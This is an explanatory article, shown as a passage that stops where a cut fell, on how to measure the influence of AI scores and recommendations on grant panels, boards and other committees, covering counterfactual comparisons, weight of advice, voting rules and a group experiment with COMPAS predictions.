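# Measuring how much AI outputs shape human committee decisions

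## What it means for an AI output to influence a committee

Grant panels, parole boards, hiring panels and company boards now often read AI outputs before they decide. An AI output here is any forecast, score, recommendation, summary or draft from an AI system that reaches a committee or one of its members. Suppose a panel of five scientists has forty applications and money for ten grants. Each member receives the applications along with an AI system's score out of 100 for each application. The panel talks for a day and funds ten applications, eight of which are among the ten with the highest scores.

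The five scientists might have picked the same ten applications without the score, so their choices alone don't show whether it influenced them. Strong applications tend to get high ratings from both scientists and software, especially if the software was trained on the choices of earlier panels.

### Influence as a comparison

The influence of an AI output is the difference between what the committee decides with the output and what it would have decided without it, in the same case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) sets up this comparison for a single decision-maker, a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who chooses between cash bail and release on a signature. It defines two possible decisions for each case, one the judge would make after receiving an algorithm's risk assessment and one the judge would make without it. The assessment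 influenced the case only if these decisions differ, however carefully the judge read it.

The committee makes only one of the two decisions, either with the score or without it. Once the five scientists have read an application's score, they can't repeat the meeting as if they hadn't seen it. Asking them to reconsider and ignore the score is a poor substitute, since they remember both the score and the arguments it prompted. A second panel that never saw the score might choose differently simply because it consists of five other people.

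The missing decision therefore has to be estimated, usually from similar cases. The most useful are cases with a withheld output, which the AI system produces but nobody shows to the people who decide. In the Wisconsin trial, a computer calculated the assessment for every case, but the judge received it only if a digit in the case number was even (Imai, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, slides on the same project). Since that digit has nothing to do with the arrestee, the two groups of cases should be alike on average in everything except whether the judge saw the assessment. Comparing the two groups' decisions gives the assessment's average influence over many cases, but doesn't show which particular cases it changed. The formulas for a committee build on the same idea.

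Comparing a grants panel's decisions with and without an AI output requires defining "without" and deciding what counts as a case. Without the output, the panel could get no score at all, a summary by the funder's staff, or the score of an older system. The same output may make a large difference compared with no score and almost none compared with a staff summary. Bail decisions are more or less separate from one another, but the panel has ten grants to give, so an application that gains from its score pushes another one out. Withholding the score for half the applications in a single meeting would therefore not give a clean comparison. It may be better to treat the whole meeting as the case.

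### Agreement, use and benefit

The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the AI output, whatever the reason for the match. Suppose we treat the ten highest scorers as the system's recommendations. The panel funded eight of them and rejected 28 of the other thirty, so 36 of its 40 decisions match and the agreement rate is 90%. The same rate can occur with very different amounts of influence. If the panel would have funded the same ten applications without the score, the score had no influence on its decisions. If it would have funded only five of the high scorers and five others, the score changed at least six decisions, because at least three applications gained funding and at least three lost it.

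Without the score, the panel might also have funded eight of the top ten, but a different eight. The agreement rate would be 90% either way, even though the decisions on four applications would differ. Comparing agreement rates with and without the output therefore captures the net movement towards the output but misses changes that cancel out. The output can also push decisions away from its recommendation, as when members who distrust the system reject an application because its score looks suspiciously high.

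Several funders are running tests that can only measure agreement. UKRI, the main public funder of research in the United Kingdom, plans a retrospective trial that compares what AI would have concluded about past applications with what its panels decided. The Estonian Research Council is comparing AI assessments with existing expert evaluations, according to ERR News, in *Prorector*. The experts in such tests had decided before the AI output existed, so it could not have influenced them, however high the agreement turns out to be. These tests are a sensible first step for a funder that wants to know whether a tool is any good, but they don't show what a panel will do when it sees the tool's assessment.

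Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes both kinds of comparison. The organisation, which funds research on social problems, first checked AI rankings against four years of its own funding decisions. In its next funding round, it ran the selection as usual and then showed AI reports to key decision-makers before they settled the final shortlist. The AI output could influence decision-makers only in the second step. Even then, anyone who changed their mind after seeing the reports might have done so because of the reports or because they had more time to think.

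Use is also different from influence. Members may open the score, discuss it at length and cite it in the letter to the applicant, yet decide exactly as they would have without it. A member who never opened it may change a vote because a colleague opened it. Records of use can help establish that an output had an opportunity to influence someone, but they don't show what the committee would have decided without it.

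Influence also does not imply benefit. A score that marks down unusual projects may harm the panel's decision by leading it to reject the best application. Over-reliance, which means following the AI output when it is wrong, is harmful influence of this kind if the committee would otherwise have decided correctly. Influence is in one respect easier to measure than benefit, because measuring it requires no view on which decision was correct. Assessing benefit requires knowing how things turned out, and Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that the decision itself determines which outcomes can be observed. A judge who imposes cash bail never learns how the arrestee would have behaved if released without it. A grants panel has much the same problem with the projects it rejects.

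### How an output reaches the decision

The simplest way for an AI output to influence a committee is through a shared meeting paper, where everybody receives the same score or summary and a researcher could withhold it. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* announces a project at the UK's Open University to test AI in four roles: sorting out weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining the reviewers' opinions, and scoring separate criteria such as originality. On company boards, the output is typically more modest. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) cites an executive at a fund-services firm who finds that AI so far mostly summarises board papers and tidies up minutes. Although a summary makes no recommendation, it can change a decision by leaving out a risk that directors would have noticed in the full document.

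A member may also consult an AI system privately. Most research funders forbid reviewers to put any part of an application into one, mainly for confidentiality, according to *Navigating AI in funding* (2026) by DORA, which promotes better research assessment. Reviewers may use AI despite a ban. In Croatia, the appeals commission of the national science foundation said there was justified suspicion that reviewers had used AI tools to write their reviews, as srednja.hr reported in *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte*. Company directors often have no formal policy on AI use. Birchall mentions a director who asks an AI system to argue against every acquisition the company considers. When a member uses AI privately, the committee has no shared output to withhold, and the other members may not know that an output exists.

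A committee member can then pass the output on by retelling it. Suppose one of the five scientists asks a chatbot about an application, reads that the sample is too small, and says in the meeting, "I have doubts about the sample." The other four hear a colleague's judgement. If two of them change their votes, the AI output has influenced people who never saw it and who would truthfully deny having used it. The member may also improve the output before retelling it, for instance by checking the sample size and finding that the chatbot was wrong. What the panel hears is then partly the member's own work. The with-and-without comparison still works in principle, because it depends only on whether the panel would have decided otherwise had the member not consulted the chatbot.

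Screening influences a committee earlier, by removing cases before it meets. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain, which funds biomedical research, has three language models read each proposal and flags it for removal if all three place it in the lowest class. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas et al., 2024) describes how two human reviewers then check the flagged proposals. If either reviewer has a reasonable doubt about removing a proposal, it goes on to peer review. Otherwise, it never reaches the later panel. A study of only that panel's decisions would miss the models' effect on which proposals the panel could choose from, so measuring this influence requires starting with the full set of submissions.

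The last way AI output can influence a committee is through the submissions themselves, when applicants use AI to write the text that the committee judges. Funders complain of a surge in such applications, according to the Times Higher Education headline *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'*. *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, from RoRI, a research institute that studies science funding, concerns AI agents, which can pursue a goal over many steps and can work on a grant proposal in this way. It is hard to tell from the text how much of it AI wrote. Mari Moora, who has sat on a European Research Council panel, told ERR News in *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* that she had reviewed many more applications that she thought AI had largely written. She inferred this from their dullness and poor quality, so she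 would presumably not notice a well-written AI draft.

For this route, it is especially uncertain what would have happened without AI. The applicant might have written a weaker text, a better one, or none. Applicants may also adapt to a scoring system they expect the funder to use, a risk that Moora raised about the Estonian trial in ERR News. If they do, withholding the score from the panel will not remove all of AI's influence on the outcome, because the applicants will already have written for the score.

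### What changes when a committee decides

When a single judge decides, changing the judge's mind changes the decision. A panel's decision also depends on its decision rule, the procedure that turns individual votes into one result. Suppose a five-member panel decides by majority and would have backed a grant application by four votes to one. If an AI score turns one supporter into an opponent, the vote becomes three to two and the application still gets its grant. If the vote would have been three to two without the score, losing one supporter would reverse the result. A member is pivotal if changing their vote would change the committee's decision, and who is pivotal differs from case to case. An AI output can therefore sway individual members quite often but rarely change the committee's decisions, or sway very few members but have a large effect on decisions because those members were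 pivotal.

Other rules distribute this power differently. If a grant requires unanimity, turning one supporter into an opponent blocks it, but winning over one opponent doesn't secure it if another remains. The rule at "la Caixa" favors applicants. A proposal flagged by the models is restored if either of two reviewers has doubts, so the flag decides the outcome only if neither does. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge a pull toward agreeing with the algorithm, since a reviewer who does so avoids having to justify a decision of their own.

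Some committees average their members' scores. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all panel members give a final score after the discussion and the institutes take the mean, as Mondaq's *End Of The Score?* (2026) explains. On a panel of five, a member who changes their score by one point moves the mean by a fifth of a point, which matters only for applications near the funding line. But NIH panels generally discuss only the top half of applications, ranked by the reviewers' preliminary scores, so a reviewer who privately consulted an AI system before giving a preliminary score could keep an application from being discussed. After the panel has scored the applications, NIH staff draw up funding recommendations that also take the agency's priorities into account. A study therefore has to state whether it measures influence on the panel's scores or on which applications get funded.

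A few boards have included AI in the vote itself. Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave voting rights to an AI board member, which the country's financial regulator considers a breach of national law. She also relays an account of boards using AI to break a deadlock, which is normally the chair's job. A slight influence matters most when a board is evenly split.

Members influence one another too, so an output's effect on a committee is not simply the sum of its effects on the members. A persuasive colleague may spread one chatbot's argument to the whole committee. An expert may quickly refute it, in which case an output that swayed three members when they read it privately has no influence on the result. Several members may also consult the same system separately and arrive with similar opinions, which the others mistake for independent agreement. Mark Freebairn,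 who advises boards for the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely on it too heavily.

Much of this exchange leaves no record. Minutes usually give the decision and some of the reasons. Logs required by law or a funder cover what people did in the software. Off-record discussion is talk between members that no log, transcript or minute captures. It includes corridor conversations, phone calls and pre-meetings, where members informally settle matters before the formal meeting. Members can pass on an AI output in such talk or dismiss it. In our panel's case, the documents might show that five members each opened the score and that the vote matched it, even though the conversation that decided the matter took place over breakfast and was not about the score.

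### Who wants the measurement

Overseers have a legal reason to ask whether an AI output influences a committee's decision. The European Union's AI Act imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems in areas such as recruitment and university admissions, but exempts some systems that do not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) defines these as systems that have no impact on the substance of the decision, and thereby on its outcome. The Commission would not classify a system that scores or ranks cases as merely procedural, and it considers any system intended to give a specific recommendation on a case to have a decisive role.

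Providers classify their own systems before sale, based on the task they intend the system to perform. This doesn't involve a count of changed decisions, so it differs from the with-and-without comparison, although the two sound similar. An overseer who had such a count could check whether a supposedly minor tool had changed many decisions. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the European Commission notes that the high-risk rules now apply only from December 2027 and August 2028.

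Moora argued in ERR News that if an AI output influences a funding decision, it becomes harder to establish whether the decision was justified and lawful, and harder for the applicant to challenge it. In British law, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a set of law enforcement provisions that Parliament has since amended, treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. In *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, is consulting on how to draw a similar line under the general data protection rules. Five scientists who argue for a day are plainly involved, but an AI score may still have determined the outcome in several of their cases. A rejected applicant would most like to know whether the panel would have funded their project without the score, but nobody can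 observe that comparison. An average over many cases may support a complaint about the procedure, but it will seldom prove anything about a single refusal.

The committee also has a practical reason to measure the score's influence. If the score changes nothing, the funder is paying for something that only gives members more to read. If it has a large effect, members may want to know at what stage, because a score that determines which applications they discuss calls for a different remedy from one that changes the result of a close vote.

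## Formulas for influence, from one member to the whole committee

In this invented example, a reviewer reads 100 grant applications. For each one, she notes whether she would fund it, sees an AI system's recommendation to fund or reject it, and then gives her final answer. For simplicity, we assume that the right answers later become known. The results below are enough to calculate the usual measures of how much one person relies on AI.

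| AI recommendation | Her first answer | Applications | Answers she changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

### Agreement, switching and over-reliance

Her first answers matched the AI recommendation on 70 of the 100 applications, and she switched to it on another 12, so her final agreement rate is 82%. The switch rate counts only the 30 applications on which she and the AI system first disagreed, so hers is 12 out of 30, or 40%. Some researchers divide by all the recommendations instead, which gives 12%, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a published switch rate.

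The AI recommendation was wrong for 20 applications, and her final answer matched it on nine of them. The measure in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) counts every match with a wrong AI prediction as over-reliance, which gives her a rate of 45%. But she had made five of those nine mistakes before she saw the recommendation. Of the 15 applications she first answered correctly, she switched to the wrong answer on four (27%). Lu and colleagues couldn't separate these two kinds of mistake in their experiments, because participants saw the AI prediction from the start and never recorded an independent answer. They chose that set-up because it is common in practice.

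Their preparations also show how much people can agree with an AI model without being influenced by it. Before the main experiment, 34 online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, without seeing the model's predictions. The three workers with the highest agreement matched 77% of the predictions, and the three with the lowest matched 30%.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) offers a simple model of the gap between agreement and influence. Each judge has a default decision for every case. When an algorithm's recommendation arrives, the judge follows it with a certain probability, called responsiveness, and otherwise sticks to the default. Since the default may match the recommendation anyway, the agreement rate is at least as high as the responsiveness. Suppose the judge's responsiveness is 20% and the default would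 match in 75% of cases:

agreement rate = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80

share of decisions changed = 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

The judge agrees with the algorithm in 80% of cases, follows it in 20% and decides differently because of it in 5%. Only the 5% counts as influence when influence is measured by comparing decisions made with and without the algorithm. The calculation probably overstates this influence, because it assumes that the judge is as willing to follow a recommendation that contradicts the default as one that confirms it.

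### Weight of advice

A yes-or-no answer either switches or stays. If the reviewer scores applications from 0 to 100, she can also move part of the way, and the weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a committee member first gives an application 40, the AI system gives it 80, and she settles on 50. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between her first score and the AI system's, so the weight of advice is 0.25. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues explain in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* that the measure treats the revised judgement as a weighted average of the first judgement and the advice. Here the average is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50.

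The formula comes from psychological experiments with human advisers. In these experiments, the "judge", the person who has to decide, makes an estimate, receives an adviser's estimate and then makes a final one. Researchers usually trace the weight of advice to Harvey and Fischer (1997), who found in *Taking advice* that even experienced judges took some advice from novices. People seemed reluctant to reject an offer of help completely. A small positive weight may therefore reflect politeness more than persuasion, though it is unclear how far this politeness extends to software.

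Later experiments replaced the adviser with algorithms and chatbots. Judges typically stick too closely to their own first estimates, according to the research summarised in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). For categorical answers, researchers mostly use the switch rate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that only the weight of advice extends to numerical estimates.

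The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. If the reviewer's first estimate and the AI system's advice are both 80, the formula gives no result, whatever her final estimate is. When the two are close but not equal, a change of a few points in her estimate can produce an extreme weight. If she starts at 78 and the AI system's advice is 80, the weight is 2 if she ends at 82 and −1 if she ends at 76.

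The weight is negative when a member moves away from the advice. If the reviewer starts at 40, sees the AI system's 80 and drops to 36 because she thinks the system overrates fashionable topics, the weight is −0.1. Researchers often replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) did so in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, noting that such values make up less than 5% of cases in earlier studies. The share could be higher on a panel whose members distrust the AI system. If one member has a weight of 0.3 and another −0.3, the average is 0, but replacing −0.3 with 0 raises it to 0.15. Some papers write the formula with absolute values, which is worse, because it counts a move away from the advice as an equally large move towards it.

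A weight of 0 doesn't always mean the advice had no effect. Schultze and colleagues asked 27 students to estimate the distances between European capitals and then showed them advice that differed from their first estimate by between 5% and 75%. When the advice was closest, students kept their estimate about 80% of the time but became more confident in it. The gain in confidence shrank as the difference grew and disappeared at roughly 35% to 40%. An experiment on the calorie content of foods produced a similar pattern. Extra confidence could matter a good deal on a committee, because a member who feels confirmed may argue harder for a view that hasn't changed.

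Committee members also hear from several advisers. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) examines a decision-maker who has both a regular adviser and a personal AI system, and asks how much weight the decision-maker gives the AI system compared with the adviser and their own prior judgement. One final estimate isn't enough to determine these weights. Suppose a member starts at 40, a staff officer recommends 60, the AI system gives an estimate of 80 and the member ends at 56. The member may have given the officer a weight of 0.8 and the AI system none, or the AI system 0.4 and the officer none. Many combinations in between fit equally well. Separating the weights requires many cases in which the two pieces of advice vary independently, or an experiment that withholds one of them.

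### Measures that go beyond agreement

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) try to replace agreement with a measure closer to influence. They reanalysed four studies in which clinicians gave an initial diagnosis, saw the output of a mostly simulated AI system and then gave a final diagnosis. The clinicians read knee MRI scans, heart traces (ECGs), spinal X-rays or endoscopy videos. The endoscopy study supplied about 12,000 of the roughly 15,000 decisions, so it dominates the pooled figures. The paper reports 330 clinicians, but the four samples it describes add up to 314.

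Across the four studies, the final diagnosis agreed with the AI output 79% of the time, but most of that agreement existed before the clinicians saw the output. Clinicians switched to the AI system's answer after only 7% of its outputs. Campagner and colleagues call this rate deference strength.

Their influence index corrects agreement for chance and subtracts the level before the AI output from the level after it. The reviewer with 100 applications shows how this works. If she and the AI system each approve half of the applications, they would agree on 50% by luck. The simplest correction subtracts this 50% from the agreement rate and divides by the 50% that luck leaves over:

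before: (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40

after: (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64

She changed 12% of her answers, but her influence index is 0.24 because the correction halves the scale and so doubles the result. The pooled index for the clinicians is 0.14, again about twice the share of diagnoses that moved to the AI system's answer, so it does not mean that the AI output changed 14% of diagnoses.

Like a plain comparison of agreement rates, the index misses changes that cancel out. In the X-ray study, which had the highest index at 0.27, seven orthopaedists changed 24% of their diagnoses, but only 19% of all diagnoses changed to agree with the AI output. The other changes, only about four diagnoses at 12 images per person, were away from an answer shared with the AI output. The MRI figure needs particular caution because the index is 0.00 for the whole study but positive in every subgroup, from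 0.03 to 0.18, and it is hard to see how both can be right.

Another measure, appropriate influence, asks whether people responded to the AI output in the right way. It first counts the cases in which a clinician corrected a mistake by following correct advice or reached the right diagnosis despite wrong advice. If the clinician and the AI system agreed throughout, the case counts only if the clinician became more confident when both were right, or less confident when both were wrong. Campagner and colleagues call the resulting share appropriate reliance and compare it with the share they would expect by chance:

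appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance) / (1 − appropriate reliance expected by chance)

The result is slightly below chance overall (−0.05) and far below chance for MRI (−0.59), even though the radiologists' final diagnoses were, if anything, slightly more accurate than their first ones. The chance model assumes that confidence always rises or falls, with equal probability, so a radiologist who was right, saw the AI system agree and stayed equally confident counts against the score. The radiologists' first diagnoses were right in 79% of cases and the AI system was right in 80%, so both must have been right in at least 59%. Many of the cases counted as failures were presumably of this harmless kind.

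All these measures use a person's first answer as a proxy for what they would have decided without the AI output. This is better than measuring agreement, but it is not quite a comparison of decisions made with and without the AI output. In the endoscopy study, clinicians watched each video a second time with the AI markings on it, so extra time to think may explain some of the changes, as in the Stanford Impact Labs test. A comparison group that watched the plain video twice would have helped separate the effect of the markings from the effect of a second viewing. The clinicians also decided individually rather than as a committee.

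### From votes to a decision

Even a perfect measure of each member's response doesn't give the influence on the committee. Suppose five members vote independently, each with a 50% chance of voting yes, and an AI output raises every member's chance to 60%. The chance of a majority for yes is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five yes votes:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

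If an AI output raises each of five members' chance of voting yes by 10 points, from 50% to 60%, and they vote independently, the chance of a majority yes rises by 18.3 points, from 50% to 68.3%. If the committee needs unanimity, the chance of a yes rises from 3.1% (0.5⁵) to 7.8% (0.6⁵).

The difference comes from how often each member is pivotal. Under majority rule, a member is pivotal when the other four split two against two, which happens 37.5% of the time if each has a 50% chance of voting yes. Making just one member ten percentage points more likely to vote yes would raise the committee's chance of a yes decision by 3.75 points. Under unanimity, a member is pivotal only if the other four all vote yes, which happens 6.25% of the time, so the same change would add about 0.6 points.

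It would be wrong to conclude that unanimity always protects a committee from AI influence. The starting point matters as well:

| Each member's chance of voting yes | Majority for yes | Unanimous yes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 3.1% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 32.8% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 59.0% |

If each member would support a strong application with 80% probability, raising that probability by ten points barely changes the chance of a majority but adds 26 points to the chance of unanimity, because a single remaining doubter often decides whether the vote is unanimous. An influence estimate from one set of cases may therefore not apply to another, even if the committee, its rule and the members' response to the AI output stay the same.

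The calculations so far assume that members vote independently, which is implausible once they have all read the same score. Suppose instead that the output persuades every member to vote yes in one case out of five and has no effect in the other four. Each member still votes yes 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), but the committee reaches a majority for yes in 60% of cases rather than 68.3%, and a unanimous yes in 22.5% rather than 7.8%. Readers could not distinguish these situations from a study that reported only the average change per member.

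A shared output can also make the committee less accurate without making any member less accurate. Jury theorems, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) survey in *Jury Theorems*, explain why a majority vote can be more accurate than one person. If five members are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 83.7% of the time, because the others usually outvote a member who is wrong. If all five instead read an AI output that is also right 70% of the time, each might be right with 85% probability when the output is right and 35% when it is wrong. Each member is then still right 70% of the time overall (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35), but the majority's accuracy falls to 75.2%. When the output is wrong, the majority is right less than a quarter of the time. If everyone copied the output, the committee would be right 70% of the time, the same as a single member.

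Committee members' opinions can be dependent even if the members have never spoken to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) argue in *Independent opinions?* that what independence means depends on the causal network behind the opinions, including evidence that everyone sees. Separate rooms and secret ballots stop members from influencing one another, but they don't remove the effect of a common briefing.

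### What discussion does to one consultation

Committees usually talk before they vote, and some members influence the discussion more than others. The DeGroot model is a standard way to describe this. In each round of discussion, every member replaces their estimate with a weighted average of all the members' estimates, including their own. Under fairly mild conditions, the estimates converge on a single number after repeated rounds. That number is a weighted average of the initial estimates, in which a member's weight depends on who listens to them and on who listens to those listeners.

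Take three members who first score an application at 40, 60 and 60. Suppose everyone gives the first member's view a weight of 0.5 and the other two views 0.25 each. They then agree after a single round:

0.5 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 60 = 50

An AI system would score the application at 80. If only the first member consults it and moves halfway to that score, from 40 to 60, the group's estimate rises from 50 to 60. If only the second member consults it and moves halfway, from 60 to 70, the group's estimate rises from 50 to 52.5. In both cases, the interaction log, the automatic record of what members did in the AI system, contains one consultation. With a funding line of 55, the applicant would get a grant only in the first case.

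When one member consults the system, the shift in the group's estimate is the product of three numbers:

shift = weight in discussion × weight of advice × (advice − first estimate)

This gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10 for the first member and 0.25 × 0.5 × 20 = 2.5 for the second. Both have the same weight of advice, but the first member's consultation has four times the effect because that member counts for twice as much in the discussion and started twice as far from the AI system's score. A log might contain the score and perhaps the member's first estimate, but it won't show how much weight members give each other's views. Researchers have to estimate those weights from ballots or other traces, and the accuracy of the estimates depends on the model used.

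Real discussion is less regular than repeated averaging. If the first member brings back a fact from the AI system that nobody else knew, the others may change their views much more than their usual regard for that member would suggest.

An AI system can also change how much weight the group gives each member's view. Suppose it tells the first member 40, which is what that member already thought. The weight of advice is undefined, and the member's estimate doesn't change. But if the member now speaks with more confidence, and the others respond by giving that view a weight of 0.6 and the remaining two views 0.2 each, the group's estimate falls from 50 to 48. Schultze and colleagues studied people working alone, so whether confidence gained this way influences a group is a separate question. If it does, measuring each member's change of mind would miss the effect.

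### When either cause would have been enough

Suppose the chair of a panel strongly supports an application and the AI system gives it a very high score. Either one would have been enough to get the application funded, so removing just the score or just the chair's support doesn't change the decision. The with-and-without comparison therefore gives each of them zero influence, even though the panel would have rejected the application if both had been removed.

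This result is awkward if the aim is to give credit or blame. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids it by adding the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each adds. If the AI score comes first, it turns a rejection into a grant and the chair adds nothing. If the chair comes first, the chair gets the grant and the score adds nothing. Writing 1 for a grant and 0 for a rejection, the credit for the AI score is:

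½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The chair gets the other half. When the same method is used to measure voters' power, it is called the Shapley–Shubik index, one of several that the chapter *Voting Power* covers. The Mathematics Democracy Institute gives an example with four voters who hold different numbers of votes. Across the 24 orders in which they could join a coalition, voter A brings it to the required total 10 times, B and C six times each, and D twice, so A has 10/24 of the power. The index describes the voting rule, so it can't show whether A was pivotal in a particular meeting.

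An equal split of credit is reasonable, but it doesn't show what would happen if the panel stopped using the AI system. A second application might have both the chair's support and a high score, and need both to be funded. Removing either one would lead to a rejection, so each has full influence by the with-and-without comparison. The Shapley value is still one half each, because whichever cause comes second makes the difference. The score therefore has the same Shapley value for both applications, although switching off the AI system would change only the second decision. A funder deciding whether to keep the system needs the with-and-without comparison. It should also compare the outcome with both causes to the outcome with neither, or it may wrongly conclude that the score was irrelevant to the first application.

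Both calculations assume that the chair and the AI score are separate causes. If the chair supported the first application only because of the score, then without the score the chair would not have supported it and the panel would have rejected it, so the score's influence would be total. The vote and the minutes could be the same in both cases, because the cases differ in what the chair would have thought without the score.

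## Laboratory experiments with small groups

A real panel decides each case once. In a laboratory, dozens of groups can decide the same case, some with an AI output and some without it. Researchers can also ask members for their own answers before the discussion starts and then record the discussion. Some experiments omit parts of this design, which limits how well their results measure the AI's influence.

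### Groups and individuals with the same predictions

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared people who decided alone with people who decided in groups. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read short profiles of real defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each profile appeared next to the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that many US states have used.

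Participants first practised on eight defendants and learned after each one whether the person had reoffended, which gave them some idea of how often COMPAS was wrong. They then judged six more defendants without feedback and earned 40 cents for each correct answer. Ninety-three people did this alone. The other 233 worked in 92 groups, discussed each defendant in a chatroom and could move on only when all members had chosen the same answer.

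| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Matched COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Matched COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected COMPAS when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct answers | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The 13-point gap in the first row is about half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium-sized effect. The first three differences are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy isn't. COMPAS was right about only 17 of the 30 defendants in the pool, so following it more often had little to offer. Groups followed it 13 points more often when it was right and 15 points more often when it was wrong, and the gains and losses nearly cancel:

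0.567 × 13 − 0.433 × 15 = 0.9 points

With a tool that was right 90% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have raised accuracy by about ten points.

Groups sometimes correctly overruled COMPAS, and when they did, their members were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about White ones, while the gap for groups was two points. The smaller gap is surprising because COMPAS wrongly predicts reoffending more often for Black defendants, and groups followed it more than individuals did. Groups and individuals did not differ reliably on other measures of fairness or on a test of how well they understood which features drove the predictions. Group members also gave COMPAS slightly more of the credit for correct answers than individuals did.

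### How the prediction entered the chat

In many groups, the first member to write either agreed with COMPAS's prediction or summarised it along with the defendant's record. The software encouraged this by opening every chat with a message from a "risk analysis bot" that announced the prediction. Later, some members cited COMPAS to support a view they had formed from the profile, and others reminded the group of mistakes COMPAS had made in the practice round.

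Groups also used COMPAS's predictions to settle disagreements. In one group, a member leaned towards predicting that a man charged with stealing a car would reoffend, and another thought he would not. The third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Another group rejected COMPAS's prediction within four messages. One member objected that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the other two gave way at once. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the prediction when members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when somebody is sure that it's wrong, but a few chat excerpts aren't enough to test this.

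Tie-breaking could matter a good deal here, because 43 of the 92 groups had only two members after others dropped out. Suppose each member would match COMPAS 60% of the time, as individuals did, and members form their opinions independently. Suppose also that groups of three follow their majority and that pairs who disagree always go with the machine:

groups of three: 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

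pairs: 1 − 0.4² = 0.84

all groups: (49 × 0.648 + 43 × 0.84) / 92 = 0.74

This is almost exactly the groups' 73%. The assumptions are crude, but routinely using COMPAS to break ties could produce the whole difference, even if nobody in a group trusted it more than people deciding alone did. If so, the effect should be much larger in pairs than in groups of three, and it might largely disappear on a five-member committee that decides by majority.

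One result counts against this explanation. Participants' predictions about defendants before the main experiment, made without COMPAS, showed how race and the seriousness of the charge affected their judgments. The thirteen groups whose members had opposing tendencies should have needed a tiebreaker more often, yet they matched COMPAS in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the other groups. Thirteen groups are too few to settle the matter, and Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into this comparison.

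Some groups never mentioned COMPAS. They may have ignored it, or it may have shaped each member's opinion before the typed discussion began. Researchers can't tell which happened, even from a complete transcript.

### Does the difference measure influence?

Chiang and colleagues measure reliance as agreement with COMPAS's predictions, and their main experiment had no groups that decided without them. The 13 points are therefore the difference in agreement between groups and individuals when both can see the prediction. They don't measure how much COMPAS changed the groups' decisions.

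In a separate pilot study, people who judged the same defendants without seeing COMPAS's predictions matched them 42.3% of the time, so seeing the predictions seems to have moved individuals roughly 18 points towards them. There is no such figure for groups, so the experiment can't show how far COMPAS moved them. It moved groups by 31 points if they would also have matched it in 42% of cases without seeing it, but by 18 points, the same as individuals, if discussion alone would have brought them to 55%.

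The assignment was also not fully random, because people assigned to a group went to the individual arm instead if they waited more than five minutes for other members. They make up 22 of the 93 individuals and may differ from the rest, for instance because they took part at a quieter time of day. However, they are unlikely to explain the result. For the original 71 individuals to have matched COMPAS as often as the groups did, the 22 reassigned participants would have to have matched it only 18% of the time.

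Dropouts are a more serious concern, because the software removed group members who did nothing for two minutes and so kept the more attentive ones. It is reassuring that the two arms performed alike in the practice round. A better design would analyse everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, and would add groups that discuss the same defendants without COMPAS.

### When each member knows something different

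Two experiments from 2025 did include groups without AI. Both used a hidden profile, a task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Groups are known to do this poorly. They mostly discuss facts that everyone already has, and often choose the option most members preferred at the start.

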